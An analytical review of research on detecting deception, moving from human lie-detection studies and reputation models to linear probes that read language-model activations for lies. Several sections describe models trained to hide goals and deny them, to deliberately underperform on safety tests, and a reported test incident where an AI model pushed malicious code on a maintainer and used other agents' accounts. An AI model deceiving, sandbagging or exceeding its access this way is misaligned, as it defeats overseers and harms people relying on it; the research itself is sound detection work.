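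Some researchers agree that people are trusting but don't accept that belief is a default. In *Lie–truth judgments*, Levine and Chris Street compare the theory with Street's rival account, which holds that people use whatever information they have, roughly as Bayesian reasoning would recommend. Someone with no useful cues relies on how common honesty usually is, and so tends to believe. The two accounts make many of the same predictions, and they would be especially hard to distinguish in a game like Werewolf, where everyone knows from the rules that somebody is lying.

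### Why experience teaches so little

Even if honest and dishonest people differ, a person can learn the difference only by finding out who was honest. *Why So Cynical?* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2010) examines one reason this is difficult. Someone who trusts a cheat discovers the mistake by being cheated, but someone who refuses to trust an honest person never learns that they were wrong.

In their experiment, which Dean describes in *The Trust Gap*, each of 120 participants had €7.50 and watched 56 short videos of other people. For each video, the participant decided whether to give the money to the person shown, in which case it would grow to €30. That person could return half or keep everything. Participants estimated that 52% of these people would return half, but 80% would. Paying participants for accurate estimates did not remove the gap.

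Some participants learned what every person in the videos had chosen, some learned this only about people they had trusted, and some learned nothing. Those who learned every choice became less cynical than the other two groups. They raised their estimate to 71% and handed over the money 70.1% of the time. Trusting pays on average if more than half the people return the money. At the original estimate, the expected return from trusting was €7.80, barely more than the certain €7.50 from not trusting. At the true rate of 80%, it was €12.

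The study supports the point about feedback, but it measured beliefs about how many strangers could be trusted. A person might correct that belief and still not know which strangers to trust. Participants with full feedback also remained below 80%. Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* mentions another possible reason for the pessimism: people err on the side of distrust because misplaced trust is harmful.

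These cynical participants need not contradict Levine's trusting ones, because believing what someone says is different from expecting a stranger to give up €15. People also act more trustingly than their expectations would justify. *Trust versus Rationality*, by Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, reports two earlier studies with a similar game. Participants put the chance that a partner would return money at 45% in one study and 59% in the other. Judging by the odds they demanded for an ordinary gamble, only 30% of participants should have trusted their partner, but 64% did in one study and 56% in the other.

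Dunning and colleagues think people trust partly because they feel they ought to, and because refusing would insult the other person's character. If that is right, people who expect to be let down sometimes trust anyway out of politeness, which gives them some feedback on whether their pessimism was justified. A program that trusts only when it expects to gain would not get this feedback.

### A wrong belief that corrects itself, and one that doesn't

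Suppose 80% of new sellers ship what they promise, and a purchase is worthwhile if the chance of shipping is at least 50%. One buyer starts out as if they had already seen five sellers, two of whom shipped, and so puts the chance at 40%. This buyer never buys, so they never learn whether a seller would have shipped, and they still put the chance at 40% after a thousand offers.

Another buyer begins as though three of five sellers had shipped, which gives an estimate of 60%, and so starts buying. If 16 of the next 20 sellers ship, the estimate rises to 19 out of 25, or 76%. The two buyers are in the same market, and their starting assumptions differed by a single imaginary seller. If the cautious buyer could see what those 20 sellers did with other customers, that buyer's estimate would rise from 40% to 72%.

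Excessive trust tends to correct itself. If only 30% of sellers shipped, the buyer who began at 60% would soon lose some money and stop buying. But bad luck can also create lasting distrust. In the honest market, there is a 4% chance that the first two sellers will both cheat this buyer. The estimate then falls to three out of seven, or 43%, and the buyer stops for good. *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (Denrell, 2005) uses the same mechanism to explain why bad first impressions last longer than good ones. People avoid those who make a bad impression, so they learn nothing more about them.

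The same thing can happen with beliefs about cues. A buyer who thinks spelling mistakes indicate fraud, and so never buys from anyone who makes them, can't discover that careless spellers ship as reliably as everyone else.

Successful lies make people underestimate how common lying is. *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* notes that people never discover most everyday deceptions. If a person hears 20 lies among 100 statements and later discovers five, it will seem to them that about 5% of statements are lies. Those five probably came from the clumsier liars, so the person may also learn to look for signs that better liars don't show.

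Toshio Yamagishi offers a more hopeful account, which Carter and Weber (2010) summarise. People who generally trust others take more social risks, so they get more varied experience and learn more about what cheats are like. The example of the two buyers makes this plausible. However, *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* reports that larger replication efforts have not supported the claim that trusting people detect lies better, and that trust was associated with a stronger truth bias. Trusting people's extra experience may still leave out the lies that succeeded, or a speaker's manner may reveal little about whether they are lying, however experienced the observer is.

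### What changes in a simulator

A training program that reveals every role at the end of a game removes much of this problem. The agent can learn which honest players it voted out and which liars it believed, and it can collect thousands of such cases without anyone losing a deposit. This is probably an AI system's greatest advantage over a person in learning to detect deception, if the developer rewards correct judgements as well as wins.

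Trustworthiness is harder to reveal than a dealt card. If an agent refuses to trade, there may be no outcome to reveal, because the partner never has to choose between shipping and cheating. The program can make partners choose in advance, which is how an experiment like Fetchenhauer and Dunning's can reveal the choices of people whom nobody trusted. If the partners are software, the program can also return to the point of refusal and run the trade as though the agent had accepted. Developers can also make the agent occasionally trust at random, so that it keeps learning after an early run of bad luck.

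These remedies mostly stop working outside the simulator. Real sellers don't reveal what they would have done, and some of their lies will succeed. An agent that keeps learning from its own trades could gradually become as cynical as the cautious buyer. An agent that stops learning avoids this, but it keeps the expectations it learned in training. If it trained in a game where several players always lie, it may suspect an ordinary honest seller.

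### When liars copy the signs of honesty

So far, the liars have not responded to being caught. Suppose that a market has 80 honest sellers and 20 liars, and that every honest seller shows some sign, such as a calm and detailed answer to questions. If no liar shows it, the sign identifies honest sellers perfectly. If a share m of the liars fake it, the chance that a seller who shows it is honest becomes:

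80 / (80 + 20m)

| Share of liars who fake the sign | Honest sellers showing it | Liars showing it | Chance that a seller showing it is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 0 | 100% |
| 25% | 80 | 5 | 94% |
| 50% | 80 | 10 | 89% |
| 100% | 80 | 20 | 80% |

When every liar fakes the sign, a buyer who sees it still knows only that 80% of sellers are honest. A detector that scored perfectly on last year's liars can therefore become useless because the liars changed, even if the detector and the honest sellers stayed the same.

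A liar will fake the sign if the gain exceeds the cost, but the gain depends on whether buyers still believe the sign. Suppose buyers pay a deposit only when a seller is at least 90% likely to be honest. Once more than 44% of liars fake the sign, a seller who shows it is less than 90% likely to be honest. If buyers then ignore the sign, liars no longer gain by faking it and stop, so it becomes trustworthy again.

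In the simplest model, the rate of faking settles at 44%, and buyers accept just enough of the sellers who show the sign for liars to break even. If faking costs €200 and a deposit is worth €2,000 to a liar, buyers accept one in ten of these sellers. The sign keeps some of its value, but because it is cheap to fake, honest sellers lose nine sales out of ten.

Economists call a message cheap talk when it takes no money or effort to send, whether or not it is true, and the listener can't verify it. A seller's claim that "I always ship" is an example. Cheap talk can still be informative when both sides want the same thing. For instance, a seller who intends to deliver has no reason to give a false delivery date. It is least useful when the speaker gains from the listener's mistake, which is when a buyer most wants to know the truth. For a language model, nearly everything in a single message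 is cheap talk, including the calm tone and the detail.

A costly signal is one that liars can't afford, or that costs them more than it costs honest people. The laptop seller might leave €3,000 with an independent agent, who will give it to the buyer if the laptops don't work. This costs an honest seller very little, but a liar would lose €3,000 to gain €2,000. No sensible liar would make the offer, so m stays at zero. The signal depends on this difference in cost, so an expensive website is a weak signal if a swindler can pay for one as easily as an honest seller.

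### Liars who believe what they say

Frank expected emotional signs to be informative because people can't easily control them. In his 1976 foreword to *The Selfish Gene*, the biologist Robert Trivers suggested how deceivers might get around this. If animals deceive one another, selection should favour those that detect deception. That should in turn favour some self-deception, because deceivers who don't know they are deceiving won't show the subtle signs of knowing it. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the sentence in which Trivers made this argument may have the highest ratio of profundity to words in the history of the social sciences, but he complains that social psychologists often apply the theory too glibly.

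Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) argue in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others without displaying the cues that accompany conscious deception. It also spares the deceiver mental effort, since a person who believes a false story doesn't have to keep the true one in mind while telling it.

The laptop seller could achieve something similar by never switching the laptops on. The seller can then calmly say that they all work as far as anyone knows. Since the seller doesn't believe this is false, a perfect detector of conscious lies would find nothing, though switching on a laptop would still reveal the problem. But self-deception also disadvantages the seller, who no longer knows which laptops work and may make bad decisions as a result.

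Trivers's account fits with Levine's less well than it first appears to. If lying shows as little as Levine thinks, self-deception has few signs to hide. A supporter of Trivers could answer that lies show little today because self-deception has been hiding the signs for a very long time. Both accounts would lead us to expect weak cues, so finding them doesn't help us choose between the two.

### Signs that survive, and detectors that learn

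The usual reply to the argument from adaptation is that it applies only to signs that liars can copy without much difficulty or risk. Frank can accept the table and say that blushes and tones of voice belong in its top row. That is a claim about human bodies that can't be settled with the formula, and Levine's findings on demeanour are evidence against it. Other signs seem harder to copy. To keep a false story consistent with what other people know, a liar has to know what they know, and this gets harder as the story gets longer. In Werewolf, any player can claim to be the seer, but a werewolf who does so may find the claim harder to maintain as evidence accumulates, because it may contradict the real seer or the result of a later vote.

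Detectors can also learn. When liars copy one sign of honesty, a good detector gives it less weight and looks for another, which liars can't copy until they work out what it is. They also get poor feedback. If a buyer ignores a dishonest laptop seller's offer, the seller doesn't find out whether the price, the deadline or the wording was the problem. Liars therefore take time to adapt, and a detector that keeps its reasons private may stay ahead of them for quite a while.

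That protection is weaker when the liars are programs. In multi-agent training, the liar may get as much feedback as the detector and can practise as often. Even after training, someone with a copy of the detector can try thousands of versions of a message and send the one it rates least suspicious. Whether detectors keep up depends on how quickly each side learns and how many hard-to-fake signs exist. Finding out requires experiments with liars that adapt.

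## The view that records and inspection should replace impressions

If liars can copy any sign of honesty that is easy to produce, the laptop buyer may do better to stop studying the seller's message. The buyer could find out how the seller treated earlier customers, or ask to switch on a few of the laptops. If the seller is a program, the buyer could ask to look inside it. People who favour these checks can accept that impressions have some value, as long as they show that checking works better and takes reasonable effort. That seems easier to show when the buyer is an AI system that can read a thousand reviews in a moment.

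### How a record can keep traders honest

In 1998 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund published a model of indirect reciprocity, in which a person who does someone a favour later receives one from a third person who has heard about it. Each favour lowers the giver's payoff by c and raises the receiver's by a larger amount, b. People do favours for everyone except known cheats, and they know a given partner's reputation with probability q.

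Suppose that everyone behaves this way, and that each person gives one favour and receives one. Everyone ends up with b − c. A single cheat among them gives nothing, and receives a favour only when the partner hasn't heard, which is worth (1 − q)b on average. Honesty therefore pays better than cheating when:

b − c > (1 − q)b, or more simply, q > c/b

If a favour takes 1 point from the giver and gives the receiver 4, honest people get 3 each, and cheating spreads when people know less than 25% of all reputations. A cheat gets 2 points when people know half of all reputations, which is less than an honest person gets, but 3.6 when they know only a tenth.

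Records are less effective at getting honesty started. Where many people cheat, honest people waste favours on cheats they haven't heard about. With the same costs and q at 50%, honest people do better than cheats only if they make up more than a third of the population. This assumes that refusing to help a known cheat doesn't damage anyone's reputation. If a record only lists refusals, people who shun cheats soon look like cheats.

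Nobody in this model has to read a face. Because one published complaint can warn every later buyer, checking may also take less effort than in Frank's model, where each cooperator scrutinises partners separately.

### Agents that learn to use records

In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) tested whether purely selfish learning agents would discover on their own how to use a record. The agents played a game in which two cooperators got 3 each and two defectors got 1 each, but a defector who met a cooperator got 4 and the cooperator got 0. When a program paired the agents at random, they learned to always defect.

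In other runs, each agent saw what every other agent had done in its latest game and then chose a partner. After about 2,500 episodes of training, the agents were getting good at picking partners who had just cooperated, whom they then exploited. Cooperating still became worthwhile, because it attracted more games. From about 5,000 episodes on, agents learned to defect against partners who had just defected. After roughly 15,000, most of them cooperated with cooperators and retaliated against defectors.

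Cheats can therefore use a record to choose whom to cheat, at least until the victims learn to use it too. The record in this experiment covered only one action, but it was always accurate and no agent could get rid of it. Agents also couldn't refuse a partner who picked them, a rule that *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) kept. A bad record would probably hurt a defector more in a real market, where people can refuse to deal.

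In a related study, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2023), Kevin McKee and colleagues compared groups with and without anonymity. Players shared a river that somebody had to take time off to clean. Groups of people managed to keep it clean when they could recognise one another and follow each other's reputations, but not when everyone was anonymous. Groups of learning agents showed the same difference, though the researchers had built a concern for reputation into them.

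Language model agents can use a record without such training, because a program can add it to the text they read. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, had 20 agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, play a game about a shared natural resource. Each agent built up industry and an army, and could attack one neighbour per turn. If the agents used up the resource, they all lost. Before each turn, they announced whom they would attack, if anyone. In some runs, they saw a summary of how well each neighbour's past announcements had matched its actions.

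No run with these summaries exhausted the resource, compared with 13% of runs without them. The share of the resource left at the end rose from 40% to 54%, or from 46% to 61% when the prompt allowed lying. But the summaries hardly changed how often announcements turned out false, which was 44% of the time without permission to lie and 65% with it. They mainly reduced false promises of peace followed by attacks, which made up at most 2% of announcements to begin with.

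Bhandary and colleagues count every mismatch between what an agent announced and what it did as a lie, but the agent may have meant what it announced and then changed its mind. The experiment is therefore better evidence about keeping one's word than about lying. It also doesn't show how the summaries helped, since the number of attacks barely fell either. Perhaps the agents planned better once they knew whose announcements to ignore.

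### New names and borrowed reputations

A record is useful only if it belongs to the agent the buyer is dealing with. In the example where the giver of a favour loses 1 and the receiver gains 4, suppose that people know 40% of reputations, which is well above the threshold. If half of the cheats then start again under new names, people recognise only 20% of cheats. A cheat now gets 3.2, which is more than the 3 an honest person gets. Starting again is easier for a program, which can open a new account in seconds, than for a person, who can't easily change their face.

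The opposite problem is that an agent can change while its name stays the same. The owner might install a different model or give the old one new instructions, and a hundred good reviews would then describe the earlier version.

Sellers can also buy a good record, either as fake reviews or as an old account from someone leaving the business. This is worthwhile for a cheat whenever it costs less than the €2,000 deposit. A cheat can instead earn the record by honestly selling €10 cables for a year. Those sales are weak evidence of trustworthiness, because the seller had little to gain by cheating.

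A marketplace can charge a high fee for new accounts or limit newcomers to small orders. Either measure makes cheating less attractive but also burdens honest newcomers.

### Seeing how an agent decides

The philosopher David Gauthier asked in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) when a disposition to cooperate would benefit the person who has it, even if two people meet only once. It clearly would if people were transparent, so that everyone could see each other's dispositions, but not if they were opaque. Gauthier argued that people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their disposition imperfectly but better than by guessing.

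The joint ventures described earlier can be used to calculate how much better they need to be. In those ventures, two cooperators get 4 each, two defectors get 2 each, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose half the population are cooperators who defect whenever they suspect a partner. Let p be the chance that two cooperators recognise each other, and f the chance that a defector fools a cooperator. Cooperators then average 2 + p − f and defectors average 2 + 2f, so cooperators do better only if p is more than three times f.

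Ordinary judgement seems unlikely to be that good. In experiments, people believe 61% of truths and 53% of lies. If they judged dispositions as badly, two cooperators would trust each other only 37% of the time, while a defector would fool a cooperator 53% of the time.

Software could in principle be far more transparent. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's before moving. One such program cooperates if the other is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. If both players submit it in an example game, each gets 4 points. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 2, so neither gains by switching. This arrangement, called a program equilibrium, makes cooperation stable between strangers who will never meet again.

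Requiring an exact copy is impractical, since a single extra space would prevent the deal. Other researchers have since designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will too, which allows for differences in wording. But nobody can yet prove much of interest about a large language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers as well as on its instructions. The buyer would also need some assurance that the program they were shown is the one that will handle the deposit.

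### Looking for lies in a model's activations

Probes are less ambitious, since they don't predict what an agent will do, only whether it is saying something that it takes to be false. As a language model processes each word or part of a word, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called an activation vector (h). A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant k. The logistic function σ then converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

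score = σ(w · h + k)

For example, a vector might contain the numbers 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights of 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4 and a constant of −0.6. The total is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.5, which gives a score of 0.62. Real vectors contain thousands of numbers, and researchers usually average over all the words in an answer.

The weights come from training on examples. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and three colleagues had a model process the same factual statements under two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and one to pretend to be a deceptive person. They then trained the weights until the score separated the honest cases from the deceptive ones. They left out the last few words of each statement so that the probe couldn't simply learn whether the statement was true. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues describe and build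 on this method in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026).

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tried the probe on more realistic deception, such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety test. Its AUROC was above 0.96, and it appeared to catch at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%. That would still be impressive for a human judge, but the detection rate depended on the kind of lie.

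Later in 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues released *Liars' Bench*, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers that four language models had produced themselves. According to Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, probes trained on pairs of instructions performed near chance on most of its seven datasets, at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested a linear probe on four of the datasets with the model Mistral Small 3.1. They also trained a separate probe on each dataset. The AUROCs from the deeper of the two layers they examined were:

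| What the model lies about | Probe trained on other lies | Probe trained on this dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Itself, for instance whether it is human, in a game of persuasion | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Knowing the user's gender, after training to keep it secret | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question | 0.13 | 0.95 |

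The probes in the last column read the model's activations after a follow-up question, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, these activations evidently contain information about all four kinds of lie, even though training a probe on one kind doesn't enable it to locate the others.

The model may not have learned to hide what it knows, even with an AUROC as low as 0.13. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) offers another explanation for such results. If a probe trains only on situations where the model is supposed to answer truthfully, the true answer is always the answer that the task calls for. The probe may learn to recognise the answer the task calls for instead of the true one, and will then mistake false answers for true ones when the task calls for a lie.

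Natarajan and colleagues suspect something similar in their own tests. When a model playing a company spokesperson told an awkward truth, the standard probe flagged it as deceptive, perhaps because a loyal spokesperson would have lied. The probe also flagged a lot of harmless fiction. Its AUROC averaged 0.689 over ten test sets and ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. Choosing the best probe for each kind of lie raised the average to 0.797, but the researchers made that choice after seeing the results.

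More varied training data seems to help in some cases. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, blames narrow training data for many failures, and reports average AUROCs of 0.979 to 0.983 on unfamiliar writing styles after training on a range of styles. But when Moustafa and colleagues combined fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, the mixture was not the best training set for any of their tests.

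### Models that have learned to lie

In many of these experiments, a prompt told the models to lie. A dishonest seller's agent might instead have learned to lie in training, so Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to behave in some hidden way, such as making up citations, and to deny it when asked. It is hard to establish whether such a model really believes its denial is false, so they checked that the model acknowledged the behaviour in its written reasoning.

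The probes and a method based on the probabilities of the model's answers did much worse on these models. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on lies and on truths, fell from 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies to 0.50–0.65. A second language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but this was partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed their lies.

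Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results, including on models from the same study. Their probes are larger, and the most elaborate ones combine activations from several layers and many words. They trained on 163,016 transcripts, some from the kind of game in which Golechha and Garriga-Alonso had also tried probes. In one test, two models both denied having a particular hidden goal, which only one of them had. With the written reasoning removed, the probe caught 94% of the false denials and flagged 3% of the true ones. The visible answers gave no clue to which denials were false, so a reader could not have told them apart.

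Across eight models with hidden goals, the probe's AUROC was above 0.9 for five and between 0.63 and 0.83 for the other three, with a median of 0.908. A simpler method was to ask the model whether it had answered truthfully and measure how strongly it leaned towards yes or no. This gave a median of 0.913, so the probe had no clear advantage here, although it did better in some other tests.

One of the eight models promoted a fictional company to business customers but behaved normally with users of a free service. When a free user asked about the goal of promoting the company, the model denied having it, and the probe detected only 2% of these denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model, in that role, may not believe it has the goal, much like the laptop seller who never switches the laptops on.

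Detectors did worse on *Liars' Bench*. Al Zami and colleagues tried six, each with a threshold that flags 1% of each dataset's honest answers, and the best result on any of the four models was 47% of lies caught. These detectors were simpler than those of Hollinsworth and colleagues and faced different lies, so the two results don't contradict each other. But a buyer who doesn't know what kind of lie to expect can't assume a detector will match the better result.

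The buyer may never get to run a probe. A company can examine its own agent, but the laptop seller has little reason to let a stranger inspect its agent's internals, and a dishonest seller has a strong reason to refuse. A marketplace could host both agents and report only the probe's score, if both sides trusted it. Even then, a probe for false statements would miss a seller who misleads with true ones, which Hollinsworth and colleagues do not try to catch. It would also pass an agent that sincerely promises to ship and later changes its mind.

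### Testing the laptops

Checking what the seller offers avoids many of these difficulties, because whether a laptop works doesn't depend on what the seller believes. Suppose six of the forty laptops don't work, and the buyer tests five chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one dead laptop is 58%, and testing ten raises it to 85%. Testing five laptops therefore catches nearly as many false claims of this kind as Judge A, whose hit rate was 60%, and unlike that judge it never flags a seller whose laptops all work.

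Testing some of the laptops only works if the buyer chooses which ones and tests them before paying. It also doesn't show whether the seller will deliver the same laptops next week.

Content matters even more when one agent can appear as several. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case that the UK government's AI Security Institute made public in August 2026. During a cybersecurity test, Mythos 5, an AI model from Anthropic, attempted a real attack. It pressed the maintainer of an open-source project (the person who decides which changes go into a freely shared program) to accept malicious code. Copies of the model also used accounts that other agents had created.

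A maintainer who judges a change by how many people support it, or how reasonable they sound, can be fooled by an agent with several accounts. Reading and testing the code removes that weakness, although a well-disguised fault may still go unnoticed. Anderson doesn't report how the maintainer responded or what looked suspicious, so the case is better evidence that such checks are needed than that they work.

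### What is left for impressions

Defenders of social intuition can accept most of this and reply that impressions are for cases where these checks can't be made. The laptop seller has no record, won't let anyone inspect the agent, wants a deposit before anyone can examine a laptop, and expects an answer tonight. Somebody also has to buy from a new seller before there are any reviews, and that first buyer has little to go on except the message.

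The buyer has other options, such as ordering one laptop first or insisting that an independent agent hold the money. The missing record is also informative. If a market has 80 honest sellers and 20 cheats, and 10 of the honest sellers are new while every cheat has just changed names, then two-thirds of the sellers without a record are cheats. A buyer who knows this should be wary of all of them, however pleasant they seem.

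Impressions could also help a buyer decide what to inspect, which is perhaps a more promising use. Suppose that 20 of 100 offers are dishonest and the buyer has time to inspect 40. Choosing at random would uncover 8 of the dishonest offers on average. Choosing from those that Judge A finds suspicious would uncover about 11. A judge with the accuracy that people usually show in experiments would help the buyer uncover about 9.

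## How well people and machines can tell lies from truths

The three views disagree first about whether people who lie behave differently enough for anyone to notice. If they do, practice could make the laptop buyer a better judge; otherwise, the buyer's feeling about the message will be worth little, even with experience. Psychologists have studied this question for decades, almost always with human liars and human judges. More recently, computer scientists have tried replacing the judges with software.

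### How accurate people are

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports of experiments in which 24,483 people judged whether 4,435 speakers were lying or telling the truth. In a typical experiment, 41 judges each considered 16 statements that lasted just under a minute. The judges didn't know the speakers, had no training or equipment, and couldn't check anything before deciding.

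They called 47.55% of the lies lies, and also 38.66% of the truths, which gives the familiar accuracy of 54%. The d-prime is −0.06 − (−0.29), or about 0.23, which is less than half of Judge A's. If you picked one lie and one truth at random, the average judge would find the lie more suspicious about 56% of the time. (Calculating d-prime from averages tends to understate it somewhat when some judges are more suspicious than others.)

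Bond and DePaulo warn against dismissing people's ability to tell lies from truths. They put it at about 0.40 standard deviations, which is larger than most effects that social psychologists study. But that standard deviation measures how much judges differ from one another, while d-prime, another measure of the ability, uses how much statements vary in the suspicion they arouse. The ability can therefore look large on Bond and DePaulo's measure when judges' scores are similar, even if all the judges score poorly.

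Accuracy also varied little between experiments, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points after allowing for chance. Groups of judges who caught more lies usually accused more honest speakers as well, so the groups differed mainly in how suspicious they were. Judges detected lies better when they could hear the speaker than when they could only see the speaker. Speakers who had a special reason to want to be believed looked more deceptive, so an honest seller who badly needs a sale may look less trustworthy.

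In 343 of the 384 groups of judges, exactly half of the statements were lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses the same results and considers what this even split implies. When half of all statements are lies, about 55% of the people these judges accuse have lied, but if only a tenth were lies, that share would fall to about 12%. People are probably less suspicious in ordinary life than in a laboratory, as truth-default theory holds, so they would make fewer false accusations but also miss more lies.

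Even if the average score is 54%, a few people could be excellent judges while most are guessing. *Lie defectives*, by Bower, describes a second analysis, published in 2008, in which Bond and DePaulo looked for such people among 19,801 judges in 142 studies. Most tests are short, so any large group of judges will appear to contain some experts. On a test of 16 statements, for example, about one guesser in 26 will get at least 12 right. Bond and DePaulo therefore estimated how people would score on an infinitely long test, and found that nearly everyone would score close to 54%. The best individual scores, at about 75%, were no higher than guessing would have produced. People with professional experience of liars did no better than anyone else.

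The speakers differed from one another much more than the judges did. Some people looked credible whether or not they were lying, and judges believed these people's lies more often than they believed honest speakers who looked less credible. This agrees with Levine's finding that how honest people seem has little to do with whether they are telling the truth.

The psychologists Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman still think that a small minority of people can detect the kinds of lie they know from their work. O'Sullivan reported that experienced police officers were much better at detecting lies told by real suspects than trivial lies. An average over many unsuitable tests could miss such people. Retesting the top scorers with new speakers would show whether they are skilled, because lucky guessers would fall back to the average.

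These results suggest that dealing with liars is not enough to teach people to detect them. They don't show what people could learn with prompt, accurate feedback, which police officers rarely get.

### Weak signs or poor judges

Liars may give judges very little to notice, or judges may be looking for the wrong things. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, separated these explanations with the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised to study perception. A judge can't observe lying directly and has to infer it from cues, much as a person sees an object through a lens. Accuracy then depends on three quantities:

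accuracy = R(lie) × R(judge) × G

Accuracy here means the correlation between whether speakers lied and whether judges thought they did, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect judgement. R(lie) measures how well the cues, combined in the best possible way, predict lying. R(judge) measures how well the cues predict the judges' verdicts. G measures how closely those two sets of predictions match, so it is high when judges respond to the cues that go with lying. The formula assumes that the variation in lying that the cues don't explain is unrelated to the variation in verdicts that they don't explain.

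If the three values are 0.3, 0.7 and 1, accuracy is 0.21, about what Bond and DePaulo found when they put their results on this scale. Teaching these judges about cues would be pointless, because they already respond to the right ones. But values of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5 also give 0.21, and in that case teaching the judges to respond to the right cues could double their accuracy. We can't tell from the overall figure which case we are in.

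Hartwig and Bond therefore collected 153 samples of speakers and measured how strongly each of 66 cues went with being judged deceptive. They compared these results with an earlier analysis by DePaulo and colleagues (2003) of how strongly the cues went with actual lying. Here are some of the correlations:

| Cue | With lying | With being judged deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| More details | −0.20 | −0.37 |
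| More plausible story | −0.11 | −0.47 |
| More uncertain voice | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| More eye contact | 0.00 | −0.15 |
| Seeming more competent | −0.02 | −0.59 |

The two sets of correlations agreed fairly well across the cues, correlating at 0.59 in one comparison and 0.72 in another. Hartwig and Bond applied the full formula and found that G was very high. They conclude that people rarely rely on the wrong cues, and that accuracy is low mainly because the cues are weak, which appears in the formula as a low R(lie).

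When researchers asked people in 58 countries how to spot a liar, the most common answer in 51 of them was that liars avoid eye contact. Yet eye contact influenced people's actual verdicts less than most other cues did. People's judgements therefore seem to be better than their explanations of them, as one would expect of a social intuition, although the intuition has very little evidence to draw on.

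Not every cue fits this pattern. Of all the cues, seeming incompetent was the most strongly related to being judged deceptive, but it was almost unrelated to actually lying, although the evidence on lying came from only 90 speakers. An honest laptop seller who writes clumsily could easily lose a sale by seeming incompetent. Judges also tended to believe people with baby faces.

The correlations also can't show which cues the judges used. *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research* (Levine, 2018) points out that cues occur together. A speaker who seems incompetent may also sound uncertain and give few details, and judges probably respond to the overall impression.

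### Cues that change from one study to the next

DePaulo and colleagues examined 158 possible cues and found that most had little or no connection with lying. Blushing, which Frank emphasized, had no consistent connection. Liars did have slightly higher voices and more dilated pupils, and both are hard to control, so Frank's idea has a little support.

Levine picks out the 26 cues that at least ten studies had examined. Eighteen of them showed no reliable difference between liars and truth-tellers. The strongest of the others were a lack of detail and an uncertain voice. Liars and truth-tellers differed by 0.30 standard deviations on each. A judge who used only one of these two cues, and used it perfectly, would be right about 56% of the time.

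Measured effects also shrank as evidence accumulated. In 1981, the estimated average difference in voice pitch between lies and truths was 2.26 standard deviations, which would have made pitch an excellent lie detector. By 2003, the estimate had fallen to 0.21. Among the cues that DePaulo and colleagues reviewed, the most studied tended to have the weakest effects.

Individual experiments nevertheless keep finding strong cues. In another meta-analysis, which Levine summarises, Hartwig and Bond (2014) measured how well the cues in each experiment together predicted lying. The average correlation was 0.52, enough to classify 67.9% of statements correctly. Most of that predictive power came from the single best cue in each experiment, which was different each time.

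Part of the explanation is overfitting, which happens when a formula matches chance patterns in one set of data. If researchers fit a formula to 100 statements using ten cues unrelated to lying, it will on average seem to explain about 10% of the variation in lying, a correlation of roughly 0.3, but it will fail on new statements. Levine complains that researchers seldom test their formulas on new statements before they publish.

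He also thinks that cues can be real but hold only in some cases. In 2005, he and his colleagues trained some people to look for four cues that earlier research had supported and others to look for four useless ones. The people trained on the supported cues did worse than both the other group and people with no training. In the recordings they judged, three of the four supported cues were associated with honest statements instead of lies. The recordings featured only two speakers, who differed from each other by up to 2.72 standard deviations on a cue, while lies and truths differed by 0.35 at most.

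Learning how a particular person behaves when honest may not solve this, because the same speaker also varied considerably from one honest message to the next, and from one lie to the next. Two speakers are too few to settle the matter, but the experiment shows how someone could learn a real sign of lying from one group of liars and do worse than chance with another.

### Unconscious lie detection

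People might still pick up on lies without realising it. In 2014 Leanne ten Brinke, Dayna Stimson and Dana Carney showed people videos of suspects in a staged theft, some of whom were lying. When asked who was lying, the viewers did no better than guessing. They then sorted words related to honesty or lying while looking at the suspects' faces. On average they were quicker when the word matched the face, such as "deceitful" with a liar's face. Ten Brinke and colleagues took this as evidence that the mind detects lies unconsciously.

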